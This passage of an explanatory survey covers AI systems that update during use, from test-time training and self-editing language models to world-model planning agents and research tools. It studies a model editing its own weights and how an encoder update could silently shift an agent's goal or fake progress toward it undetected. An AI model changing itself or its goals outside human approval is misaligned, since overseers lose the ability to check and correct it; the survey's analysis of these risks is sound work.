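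The memory works with attention over a limited stretch of recent text, and with learned inputs that hold general knowledge about the task. Only the memory's weights change during use. The models were small, with 170 million to 760 million weights. Behrouz and colleagues report that the models predicted text better than other designs with a fixed-size memory, and could find details in texts of more than 2 million tokens. But *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the system, found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices open.

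### Hope, with several speeds of learning

The three Titans researchers next worked with Meisam Razaviyayn on *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). *Nested Learning* compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the present moment but form no new long-term memories. A transformer's attention responds to every token, while the weights that hold its knowledge never change after training. The team questioned this split and wanted models to learn at speeds in between.

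The Hope model contains a chain of small networks that update at different intervals. One might change every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. A network that updates often adapts quickly but also loses information quickly, though a slower network may still hold what the faster one lost.

Hope places a modified Titans memory before this chain. Titans computes keys and values with slow weights, while Hope uses fast weights to compute them and to set the step size and forgetting rate. Only the calculation of queries stays fixed. This could loosen the limit on new distinctions, because the network that computes keys changes as the model reads, so two kinds of order that began with the same key could acquire different ones.

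The published tests are only partly relevant to that. In one, the model learned two rarely written languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in its context, then translated from both into English. An ordinary model relying only on its context did far worse at this than when it learned each language separately. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the scores the ordinary model got when it learned the languages separately. Here the fast weights held vocabulary and some skill at translating.

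Another test measured how well models learned new categories, which were introduced in stages. They included 150 kinds of customer request, 77 kinds of banking query and 70 topics from Wikipedia. The researchers converted Meta's Llama 3 models to Hope's design, trained them further on 15 billion tokens, and found that they classified more accurately than the alternatives. But people had chosen and labelled the categories, as if the purchasing agent were learning "customs delay" from orders that staff had already sorted.

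Hope, trained from scratch with 1.3 billion weights, averaged 58.0% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. It was much weaker than the transformer at exact recall. In a text of about 16,000 tokens containing many labelled items, Hope picked out the requested item 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the transformer.

Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns disappears with the context. Hope's slower networks could in principle retain knowledge for longer, but one version of the design resets each network when its own stretch of text ends, and the experiments don't test a model over weeks of separate sessions.

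### Training on the text being read

The model built by Tandon and colleagues continues its ordinary training while it reads, without special keys and values. It attends to about the most recent 8,000 tokens, and after every 1,000 tokens it takes a gradient step to reduce its errors in predicting those 1,000 tokens.

While working, the model updates only the small networks in the last quarter of its layers. The attention weights and the table that turns tokens into numbers stay fixed, because changing them made training unstable. Each updated layer also has a second small network that stays fixed, to preserve what the model already knew. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers didn't store enough for the model to benefit from long texts the way a model with full attention does. Updating six layers was enough, and updating 12 helped little more.

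The model needs special preparation to update its weights usefully. Tandon and colleagues trained the starting weights to predict well after the updates, rather than before them as in ordinary training. This meant training through the updates. On texts of 8,000 tokens, it took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training. In a small trial without attention, a model that skipped this preparation did only slightly better than one with no memory.

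With 3 billion weights, the prepared model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times faster. Some of the advantage in prediction does not come from learning during use, because it appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because the starting weights only have to suit the text immediately ahead, since later updates will adapt the model to the rest.

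In a test that helps clarify what the weights retain, the researchers hid a passkey in a long text and asked the model for it at the end.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share still visible to attention | Found by test-time training | Found by full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 99% |

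The success rate is almost exactly the chance that the passkey fell within the last 8,000 tokens. The updated weights didn't help the model retrieve a passkey outside that attention window. They had kept patterns that made the rest of the text easier to predict, and a random passkey doesn't do that. A purchasing agent built this way might learn about the winter slowdown from a year of messages but lose every order number.

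In the same test, a key-value memory of the general type used in Titans also did no better than the window. However, *Nested Learning* reports that Titans and Hope found a passkey every time at 16,000 tokens. The models differed in size, training text and layout, and neither paper shows which of these accounts for the different results.

The model also trains on its own output, updating its weights after every 1,000 tokens it writes. This might let an early mistake reinforce itself. Tandon and colleagues had the model continue books for 8,000 tokens, read roughly 20 samples, and found them reasonable. That is limited evidence for a model that might work for days.

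The mathematics doesn't require the fast weights to reset. Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot-control model that kept training on its video feed and improved much more when the weights were never reset. A robot deals with one continuous environment, but a language model serving thousands of customers would need a separate saved copy of the fast weights for each, or one customer's text would affect another's answers.

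### The newest designs, and what is in products

Research in 2026 has mostly tried to make fast weights more useful and reduce the computation they require. *Select-TTT* (2026) identifies two obstacles. Many designs replace attention with special layers, so developers have to train a new model from scratch, and updating after every token is slow on chips that work best when doing many calculations at once. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) avoids training from scratch by adding a small set of fast weights to an existing model during further training. When given a prompt, the model writes all of it into those weights in a single calculation before it starts to answer.

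*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) addresses what the memory keeps. During training, it adds questions about earlier parts of the text, so that the slow weights learn to store information that might be needed to answer a later question. This seems a sensible response to the lost passkey, but it doesn't make the memory last longer. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), as in most of this work, the fast weights return to their learned starting values before each new text.

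The simplest version is already in released models. Gated DeltaNet is DeltaNet with a forgetting rate, and Alibaba's openly available Qwen3.5 models, released in February 2026, alternate it with full attention. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also uses a form of it. Each of these layers holds a table of numbers that changes with every token, as the one-weight memory does. Most engineers would call that table the model's state and describe the model as frozen, but *Delayed Supervision* counts those changes as test-time learning. The table returns to its starting values for the next text. There is no public evidence that any product built on Titans, Hope or Tandon and colleagues' method had been released by December 2026.

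### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

Fast weights follow the same update rule for every text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which the model helps determine what it will learn and the resulting weight changes persist.

Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", typically a list of things that follow from the passage. A training program then fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on that list. The researchers ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text again. To teach the model to write better self-edits, they try several for each passage, keep those that lead to the most correct answers, and train the model to write more like them. After this training, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage itself. Its own lists also worked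 better than lists written by the larger GPT-4.1.

The gain fits O'Neill and colleagues' results with varied training examples, except that SEAL learns to produce the variety itself. In this test, it still stores only facts. If the purchasing agent read a customs manual, it might write "express freight doesn't shorten inspections" and train on that sentence. The test on passages doesn't measure whether it would then apply the distinction to a new supplier.

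SEAL's other experiment is closer to learning a skill. It used small ARC puzzles, in which a few examples show how to transform one coloured grid into another. In each self-edit, the model only chose from a menu of options, such as rotating or flipping the examples to make more training data, and set how long and how fast to train. It wrote five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles, and 29 of the 40 led to a correct answer. When the model hadn't practised choosing, eight of 40 did. With its weights unchanged, it solved none of the puzzles. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with suitable settings, so the experiment measures how well it chose them.

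Lasting self-edits also require a way to check whether each edit helped. In training, SEAL could test its edits on questions with known answers, but a deployed agent rarely has such questions for the email it has just read. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. But both projects let the model choose only data and settings, which a fixed training procedure then uses to update the weights.

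### Editing weights without training

Fan, He and colleagues removed the training procedure as well in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights through a programming environment that blocked gradients and optimisers, so every new weight value had to come from code the model wrote.

A session begins with a report on how the model fails at a set of mathematics problems. The model can then inspect and change its weights, read its own internal activity, and run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. In the main series of sessions, the software also tests the finished edit on problems the model can't see during the session. The model looks at the result, then submits or withdraws the edit.

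In the first eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. It added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every Gated DeltaNet layer, which makes the layer's memory fade faster. The unedited model often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edited model reached the limit less often. Faster fading may make such loops easier to escape, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is why the edit worked.

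The edit improved the model mostly by helping it finish its answers. In an earlier session with a tighter limit, 96% of the answers it completed were already correct. The edit didn't store a mathematical fact or a new category.

Each session started again from the original weights, so no edit built on another. Fan and colleagues also emphasise that accuracy only rose over the eight sessions, but three edits would fall in rising order of accuracy by chance one time in six.

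Their repair experiment is a clearer test because a fix is known to exist. The researchers copied the model and replaced eight rows of one weight table in the copy, in layer 30 of 64, with very strong noise. The damaged copy solved none of the 200 test problems. The undamaged model had to repair it, given only the damaged weights and the information that some values were corrupt.

The model first attributed the fault to the earliest layers and tried several edits that didn't help. Then it compared the largest weight in each table with the typical one and found a weight in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the median. Its repair capped extreme values in that table and 19 others, which raised the damaged copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping the layer-30 table alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%, so the model had found the fault, but capping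 the other 19 tables did some harm. The model had tested the repair only on text, but the same repair also brought the copy back to 83% of normal accuracy on images.

The smaller models in the family did badly at both tasks:

| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Accuracy fell to 0% in its own tests; withdrew the edits | Still 0% |
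| 9 billion | Submitted an edit that cut accuracy from 47.5% to 0% | Still 0% |
| 27 billion | Withdrew one edit; a later one raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% | 33.0% |

The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise to their own weights without measuring anything first. The largest model took measurements before editing and dropped edits that its tests didn't support. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair results support this better than the self-editing results do, because the 27-billion-parameter model's successful edit came from a session with a shorter answer limit, which left time for more tests. At the limit all four sizes shared, no model improved itself. These results also come from single sessions, so another run could go differently.

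Unlike a change to fast weights, this kind of edit persists after the session, and an engineer can undo it by restoring the few tables it modified. Because the edit is a short program that names those tables, anyone can see what changed. But seeing that a bias rose by 0.5 doesn't show which answers will change, and the model itself had to run the edited version to determine that. Fan and colleagues recommend testing each new version for safety as well as accuracy, and having a person approve it before use.

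## Agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings

The purchasing agent's simulator of freight times is another kind of world model, a network that predicts what each action would lead to so that the agent can compare actions before taking one. Model-based reinforcement learning builds whole agents around such a network. Schema's programs also predicted outcomes, but they were readable code, whereas this network consists of weights and outputs lists of numbers. Most of the research concerns games and robots. These agents can compare their predictions with what happened at every step, but few use this evidence of their errors to change their weights after release.

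### The parts, and one step of use

A simple example is a cart on a straight track, with a camera above it and a photograph showing where it should stop. The encoder turns each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. Nobody chooses what those numbers mean, but in this example there is only one, and it equals the cart's position in metres. The dynamics predictor takes a latent state and a possible action and outputs the next latent state. For a move of one metre forward, it adds 1.

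The agent also needs a way to score the states it predicts. A reward predictor estimates the immediate reward, and a value predictor estimates all the reward still to come. An agent with a photograph of its goal can do without both predictors and score each predicted state by its distance from the photograph's code. For a goal at three metres, that code is 3. The planner proposes sequences of actions, runs them through the dynamics predictor and picks the sequence with the best score.

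At the start, the encoder outputs 0. The planner tries "forward, forward, forward", gets the forecast 1, 2, 3, and finds that the last state matches the goal. The cart makes only the first move, then takes a new picture and plans again. This method, called model predictive control, limits the harm from a bad forecast because the next picture replaces the forecast with an observation.

The latent state changes at every step of this loop while the weights stay the same. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes this change as updating a belief about a partly hidden situation. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that a door is locked, and its learned dynamics give a push a 90% chance of opening an unlocked door. If it pushes and the door stays shut, the probability that the door is locked rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If damp has swollen the doors so that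 a push opens an unlocked one only 30% of the time, the correct probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 59%, but the robot will keep calculating 91% until something corrects its dynamics.

The purchasing agent updates its latent state for the late shipment and its dynamics predictor for the winter slowdown. Splitting "delay" may change its encoder.

The boundary between state and dynamics depends on training. A robot that has practised with many different loads can estimate the current load from its recent movements, so a heavy load changes its latent state but not its network weights. *EPM-JEPA* (Pandya, 2026) compares giving a predictor a summary of its experience as an extra input with using that experience to modify the predictor itself.

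### MuZero and a state built for winning

MuZero, from the Google laboratory DeepMind, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without receiving the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions:

*s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

(*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

(*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

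The encoder *h* turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics function *g* takes a state and an action and returns a reward and the next state. The last function, *f*, returns a first guess at good moves (*p*) and a value (*v*). To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of possible continuations inside this model, running 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari.

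MuZero learns all three functions together from recorded play. From each recorded position, it predicts five steps ahead, and training reduces its errors in predicting the moves its search preferred, the rewards it received and the value of what followed. In tests of the trained agent, only the latent state and the search tree changed from move to move.

MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that was given the rules, and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its median Atari score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%. In Go, the learned model still worked as well as the true rules when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

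MuZero's training doesn't require *s* to resemble the board. MuZero can give two positions the same code if they have the same best moves and the same expected outcome, much as the taxi model used similar patterns for intersections with the same exits. Its ontology therefore depends on its goal from the start. If someone later wanted it to play for beautiful positions instead of wins, *s* might not contain the features that make a position beautiful.

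### Dreamer and practice in imagination

Dreamer agents do most of their planning in advance. The world model generates imagined sequences of events, and a policy, the part that chooses actions, learns from them by trial and error. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) extends DreamerV3, the third version. Its agent chooses an action with one pass through the encoder, the recurrent core that carries the latent state, and the policy, and it doesn't practice on imagined sequences during deployment.

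DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained agent found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. Each agent's world model changed as it acted, because it kept learning from its own experience, but this happened during training rather than deployment. Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 learns its latent state mainly by reconstructing what the agent observes, and less from reward, so the state should retain more information that is useful for a new goal.

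The latest version, Dreamer 4, is trained without live practice. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They trained the encoder, froze it, and trained a large transformer to predict how the game responds to mouse and keyboard input. They then trained the transformer to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks as well. Finally, they froze the transformer and trained only the policy and value predictor, using imagined games.

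The agent then played the real game with all its weights fixed. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, compared with 11% for an agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model. It found a diamond in 0.7%, which no earlier agent had done after learning from recordings alone. When a person tried 16 tasks inside each world model, Dreamer 4 simulated 14 of them well enough for the person to finish, compared with five for the best rival. Its memory covers 9.6 seconds of play, so it can fail to reproduce things that have been out of view for longer.

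Hafner and colleagues also kept the goal out of Dreamer 4's forecasts. The policy and reward parts use the transformer's representation of the game, but the task isn't an input to that representation. Telling Dreamer 4 to look for diamonds therefore can't directly make it predict more of them. Hafner now runs Embo, which develops AI for general-purpose robots. An over-optimistic forecast there could lead a robot to break something.

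### V-JEPA 2 in two unfamiliar laboratories

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the code of the next image rather than the image itself, so it can ignore details that nobody could forecast, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict their codes. They then froze the encoder and trained a dynamics predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, together with the arm's movements. The training used no rewards or labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

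During use, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples 800 possible actions, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the photograph's code, and samples new actions similar to them. It repeats this process ten times. Choosing each action takes 16 seconds. A comparison system that generates video took four minutes per action, even though it used a tenth as many samples.

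The team tried the model on arms in two laboratories that were absent from its training data, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo, a model trained to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied two photographs of intermediate stages, so they did part of the planning themselves.

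All the weights stayed fixed, which left the model sensitive to camera position. It has to infer from the image which way the arm will go when it moves along each axis, but the robot's base was often out of view. The team tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. A model that could learn from its first few wrong movements might have made this manual search unnecessary.

### AdaJEPA, which corrects itself between moves

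A robot that has practised for millions of steps can still meet unfamiliar lighting or a lighter object (NYU CDS, *The CDS Monthly Research Feature*, 2026). *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) adds one stage to the control loop, in which the agent updates some of its weights after each action. It then makes its next plan with the new weights.

The mismatch signal is the model's own forecasting error. Before acting, the model predicts the code of the next image. Then the image arrives, the encoder produces its actual code, and the loss is the average squared difference over the five most recent transitions:

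*L* = mean ‖*f*(*z*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) − sg(*z*ᵢ₊₁)‖²

Here *z*ᵢ is the code of an image, *u*ᵢ is the code of the action, and *f* is the dynamics predictor. If the forecast is 6 and the observed code is 5.4, that transition adds 0.36 to the sum. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means the update treats the observed code as fixed. Without it, the encoder could reduce the error by giving every image the same code.

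By default, the agent takes one gradient step per plan, updating only the last block of the predictor and the last stage of the encoder. This added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each plan in timing tests. When the task ends, the agent returns to its original weights, so the next task starts without the corrections.

Wang and colleagues tested small models in simulation. In one group of tests, the agent pushes a block into place. It trained on four shapes and then met three new ones, and adaptation nearly doubled its success on the new shapes. Adaptation also helped when the researchers blurred, darkened or added noise to the images. In another group, the agent steers through a maze. The researchers changed the physics, or put the agent in mazes whose layouts it had never seen. With the same type of planner as V-JEPA 2, success rates were:

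| Maze test | Frozen | Last predictor block and encoder updated | First predictor block and encoder updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 84.0% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| One-fifth of the mass | 82.0% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| Twenty times the damping | 76.0% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| Unseen layouts | 49.3% | 55.3% | 70.7% |

Each figure comes from about 150 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. The gain on unseen layouts is much too large to be due to chance, and it depended on which weights the agent changed. The new physics had a small effect, probably because the model, which sees three frames at a time, was already inferring the changed mass or damping from them, as Wang and colleagues suspect. That would be an update of the latent state.

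Adaptation helped most when the model had little training. A model trained on 1,000 examples of pushing a single shape succeeded 28.1% of the time on that shape when frozen and 60.8% when it adapted. With 16 times as many examples, the frozen model still succeeded only 43.5% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether the model acquires new concepts. The researchers trained a decoder to turn latent states back into pictures and used it to view the adapted model's forecasts. A block in red, which was new to the model, often came out in the familiar grey, and an unfamiliar shape came out as a familiar one. They conclude that adaptation recalibrates forecasts within the space the model had already learned. This fits the modest gains when they recoloured the movable block or the fixed marker red, since the model probably tells the two apart by colour. But the decoder is weak evidence, because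 it was trained only on the original pictures and would tend to draw a grey block whatever the model now represented.

AdaJEPA is therefore a good example of fast revision of dynamics, but there is no sign yet that it revises its ontology. A purchasing agent of the same design could learn during one order that express freight saves less time than expected, but it would forget this when the goods arrive.

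### A model that leans towards its goal

An agent that adapts in this way learns only about the actions it takes. If its model wrongly predicts that a detour leads nowhere, it won't take the detour and will never see the error. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, address this with an idea that Kumar helped to propose in 1982. Their method, OpTTA, adds a term to the loss:

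*L* = *L*(prediction) + *α* *L*(planning)

The planning term measures the distance between the goal and the outcome the model predicts for the planner's candidate actions. Updating the model to reduce this term makes it predict outcomes closer to the goal. The agent then acts, and either it succeeds or the failure produces a new prediction error. Reducing the prediction term then corrects the model.

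Across eight groups of tests with changed images, objects or physics, AdaJEPA's loss raised success by an average of 6.9 percentage points over a frozen model, and OpTTA raised it by 13.5. The tests also provide an outside check on AdaJEPA, whose method raised success on changed shapes from 34.7% to 55.2%, close to the original claim. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the planning term to make the model pessimistic, success fell below AdaJEPA's on both tasks they tried, so optimism does seem to be responsible for OpTTA's larger gain.

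AdaJEPA and OpTTA both lowered the success rate on a navigation task called TwoRoom. With corrupted images, the frozen model succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 57.6% for AdaJEPA and 57.2% for OpTTA. Both methods also ended slightly below the frozen model on unaltered TwoRoom, although Wang and colleagues had called adaptation safe when nothing has changed. Mete and colleagues can't yet explain the lower success rates.

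In OpTTA, unlike in Dreamer 4, the goal influences the forecasts by design. This is sensible when a failed attempt wastes only a few seconds of simulation. But anyone who uses the forecasts to judge whether a plan is safe is relying on numbers biased towards success. A robot carrying something fragile probably needs a separate, unbiased model for that check.

### Half an hour of walking on oil

A two-legged robot has learned to cope with an oily floor in a slower and more durable way. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 19-kilogram walking robot that had trained in simulation with ordinary friction and up to 3 kilograms of extra load. In one test it carried 15 kilograms, and in the other it walked on an oil-coated plastic sheet. The original policy failed all five trials in each test.

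For each condition, the team recorded about 30 minutes of real movement and used it to retrain the part of the dynamics model that predicts the robot's own sensor readings. They then froze the dynamics model and retrained the walking policy inside it. The new policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil. Five trials per condition is a small sample, but the original policy never succeeded.

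The recordings had to include bad walking because, in simulation, a dynamics model that had learned from one competent policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed at once. Dai and colleagues therefore recorded 20 different policies on the real robot, some taken from earlier in training. They also penalised the new policy for entering situations where several copies of the model gave conflicting predictions, and limited each stretch of predicted walking to two seconds. With stretches of 20 seconds, small errors built up, and success on the simulated slippery floor fell from 93.6% to 12.6%.

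A traditional alternative is to keep an ordinary physics simulator and estimate its settings from the same data. In simulated tests, this method worked almost as well for the heavy load. On the slippery floor, it estimated friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time.

The robot doesn't revise anything while it walks. People notice the failure, collect data, retrain the model and install new weights, as Cursor does with Composer. The correction lasts until someone replaces those weights, which is a clear advantage over AdaJEPA if the floor stays oily.

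### Where the goal is stored, and how it can move

MuZero's goal comes from rewards for winning, which training turns into a value function computed from the latent state. Dreamer 4 also learns to predict reward and value from the latent state. V-JEPA 2 and AdaJEPA represent the goal as a photograph encoded as a point in latent space. The walking robot's goal is a written formula that rewards, among other things, matching the commanded speed. The robot can't measure its forward speed directly, so during imagined practice the formula uses the model's estimate. Under the heavy load, retraining the dynamics model reduced the typical error in that estimate from 0.49 to 0.11 metres per second, which greatly changed what the formula rewarded even though the formula itself stayed the same.

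In all these designs, the goal depends on numbers that another part of the system produces. If an update changes those numbers, the goal can change without anyone editing it.

In the cart example, the goal is at position 3, and the agent has stored it as the code 3. Suppose that later updates change the encoder so that it outputs 1.5 times the position. The planner still targets the code 3, so it minimises (1.5*x* − 3)², where *x* is the position. This is zero at *x* = 2, so the cart stops a metre short. If the agent encodes the goal photograph again, the new encoder gives 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and the cart goes to position 3.

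The mismatch signal wouldn't reveal the fault. The dynamics predictor would be wrong at first, because it expects a one-metre move to add 1 to the code and the move now adds 1.5, but a few updates would correct that. Every later forecast would be accurate, and the agent would record a distance of zero from the goal when the cart stopped at position 2.

Wang and colleagues define the goal as the current encoder's output for the goal image, and Mete and colleagues' algorithm re-encodes that image before every plan. This takes almost no compute, but the agent must keep the image. A value function has no stored image to re-encode, so if the cart's agent had learned that value is highest at code 3, someone would have to retrain the value function after the encoder changed. Dreamer 4 avoids the problem by freezing its encoder before it learns about rewards, and V-JEPA 2 also plans with a frozen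 encoder. MuZero trains its encoder and value function together.

Encoding the goal again also fails if the new encoder no longer distinguishes the goal position from others. Suppose the track runs in both directions from zero and the new encoder outputs only the distance from zero. Positions 3 and −3 then both have the code 3, so the cart may stop at either. This is a small case of the problem of translating a goal into a changed ontology.

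If OpTTA's planning term could change the encoder, the encoder could also halve the measured distance to the goal by halving every code, without moving the cart. Mete and colleagues prevent this by letting the planning term change only the dynamics predictor.

In AdaJEPA the risk is small because the encoder gets at most a few dozen tiny updates before it resets. The risk would be larger in an agent that kept updating its encoder for months while relying on stored goal codes or an old value function. Such an agent might not need to update its encoder, though. Updating the encoder as well as the predictor usually helped a little with AdaJEPA's loss and made almost no difference with OpTTA's, where the average gain was 13.5 points with or without encoder updates.

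## AI systems for scientific research

Some AI research tools can't revise anything during use, and most of the others revise a set of probabilities, a collection of programs or a written record while their neural networks stay frozen. One might expect research tools to revise their concepts more than other systems do, because their job is to improve a model, whereas robots and game-playing agents use a model of their surroundings to get something done.

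AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes, can't revise its world model during deployment. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold on shapes that biologists had already measured. When a user enters the amino acid sequence of a new protein, AlphaFold searches databases for similar sequences in other organisms, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded chain. It then outputs a predicted shape, with a confidence score for each amino acid. If a biologist later measures the protein and finds the prediction wrong, AlphaFold's weights don't change. It can predict the shapes of proteins that nobody has studied, but only with the concepts it had on release. As with the model of planetary orbits, accurate predictions don't show which concepts those are.

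### Probabilities over a list that people wrote

A laboratory optimiser chooses which experiment to run next and updates its probabilities when the result arrives. Suppose a robot makes solar cells, many of which fail, and its operators have given it two hypotheses. One blames humidity while the cells are heated and starts with a probability of 0.4. The other blames the oven temperature and starts with 0.6. The robot dries the air and leaves the temperature alone. If humidity is the cause, a dry batch has a 90% chance of success, and if temperature is the cause, it has a 30% chance. The batch succeeds, so Bayes' rule gives

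*P*(humidity | success) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

The optimiser can use the same figures to decide whether an experiment is worth running. Its uncertainty before the test is 0.97 bits (1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). After the test, its uncertainty would be 0.69 bits on average over success and failure, so the expected information gain is 0.28 bits. The expected gain would be zero if the experiment were equally likely to succeed under both hypotheses.

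After two more successful dry batches, the probability of humidity is 95%. But if the real cause is solvent vapour from an earlier step, which happened to be low on all three days, the robot is almost certain of a wrong answer because the right one wasn't on its list. Suppose the operators had included solvent vapour with a starting probability of 0.1, scaled the other two down to 0.36 and 0.54, and given low-vapour batches the same 90% chance of success. The three successes would then have left humidity at 75%, solvent vapour at 21% and temperature at 4%, which would have given the robot a reason to vary humidity and vapour separately.

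Many real optimisers replace the list with a probability distribution over curves, such as efficiency against temperature, but people still choose the variables. An early predecessor, the "Robot Scientist" of King and colleagues, generated and tested hypotheses about the functions of genes in yeast metabolism, according to *The more you automate, the less you see*. Adding a language model is one way to get an omitted cause onto the list. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design to look for models of mechanisms using few experiments. It contrasts this with systems in which a language model both proposes and judges the hypotheses.

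### AlphaEvolve's growing stock of programs

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for better programs, including programs that construct mathematical objects. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that it keeps a population of programs and improves them in a loop that resembles natural selection. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and, usually, an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from its database and has a language model alter them. It runs and scores the new versions, then adds the best correct ones to the database for use in the next round. The language models stay frozen, so anything AlphaEvolve learns about the problem is stored in its programs and prompts.

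If the database kept only the highest-scoring programs, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a method of computing on encrypted data, mentions one remedy, the MAP-Elites algorithm. MAP-Elites groups programs by traits such as length and complexity, and keeps the best program in each group. A short program that scores 10 and a long one that scores 8 can then both stay in the database, and an altered version of the long one may later score 12.

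In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The result was new, but mathematicians could state it entirely in familiar terms. A surviving program might contain a more general idea, but the evaluator scores only what the program achieves, so a person has to read the code to find it.

People set AlphaEvolve's goal by writing its evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting what the system rewarded. The search helped them find out what they wanted. But the evaluator changes only when someone rewrites it, so it is easy to trace who is responsible for any change of goal.

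### AlphaProof and practice on easier versions

AlphaProof changes its weights while it works on a problem (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It first trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean.

When a problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates up to millions of variants and tries to prove them. Lean accepts or rejects each attempt. AlphaProof then trains on the results by reinforcement learning and returns to the original problem with the new weights. As a toy example, if the problem were to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², AlphaProof might practise on the case *n* = 3, or on the claim that the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1). Unlike most test-time training, this method learns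 from checked proofs instead of errors in predicting text.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, solved a fourth, together enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some problems took days of computing, while the human contestants had nine hours for all six. That much practice on one problem is worthwhile only if the answer is valuable or the skill carries over to other problems.

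People also supply the statement to prove, and Lean's definitions stay the same throughout. AlphaProof may develop new internal categories for types of problem as its weights change, but accepted proofs can't show whether it has, just as acceptance rates can't show whether Cursor's Composer has.

### A shared record of findings

Google's Co-Scientist takes a research goal in ordinary language and assigns different roles to several agents built on the company's Gemini model. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes one agent that generates hypotheses, another that reviews them, and a third that compares them in pairs through simulated debates. Hypotheses earn Elo ratings, as chess players do, by winning these comparisons. Other agents combine and rewrite the best hypotheses and gather lessons from the debates for later rounds.

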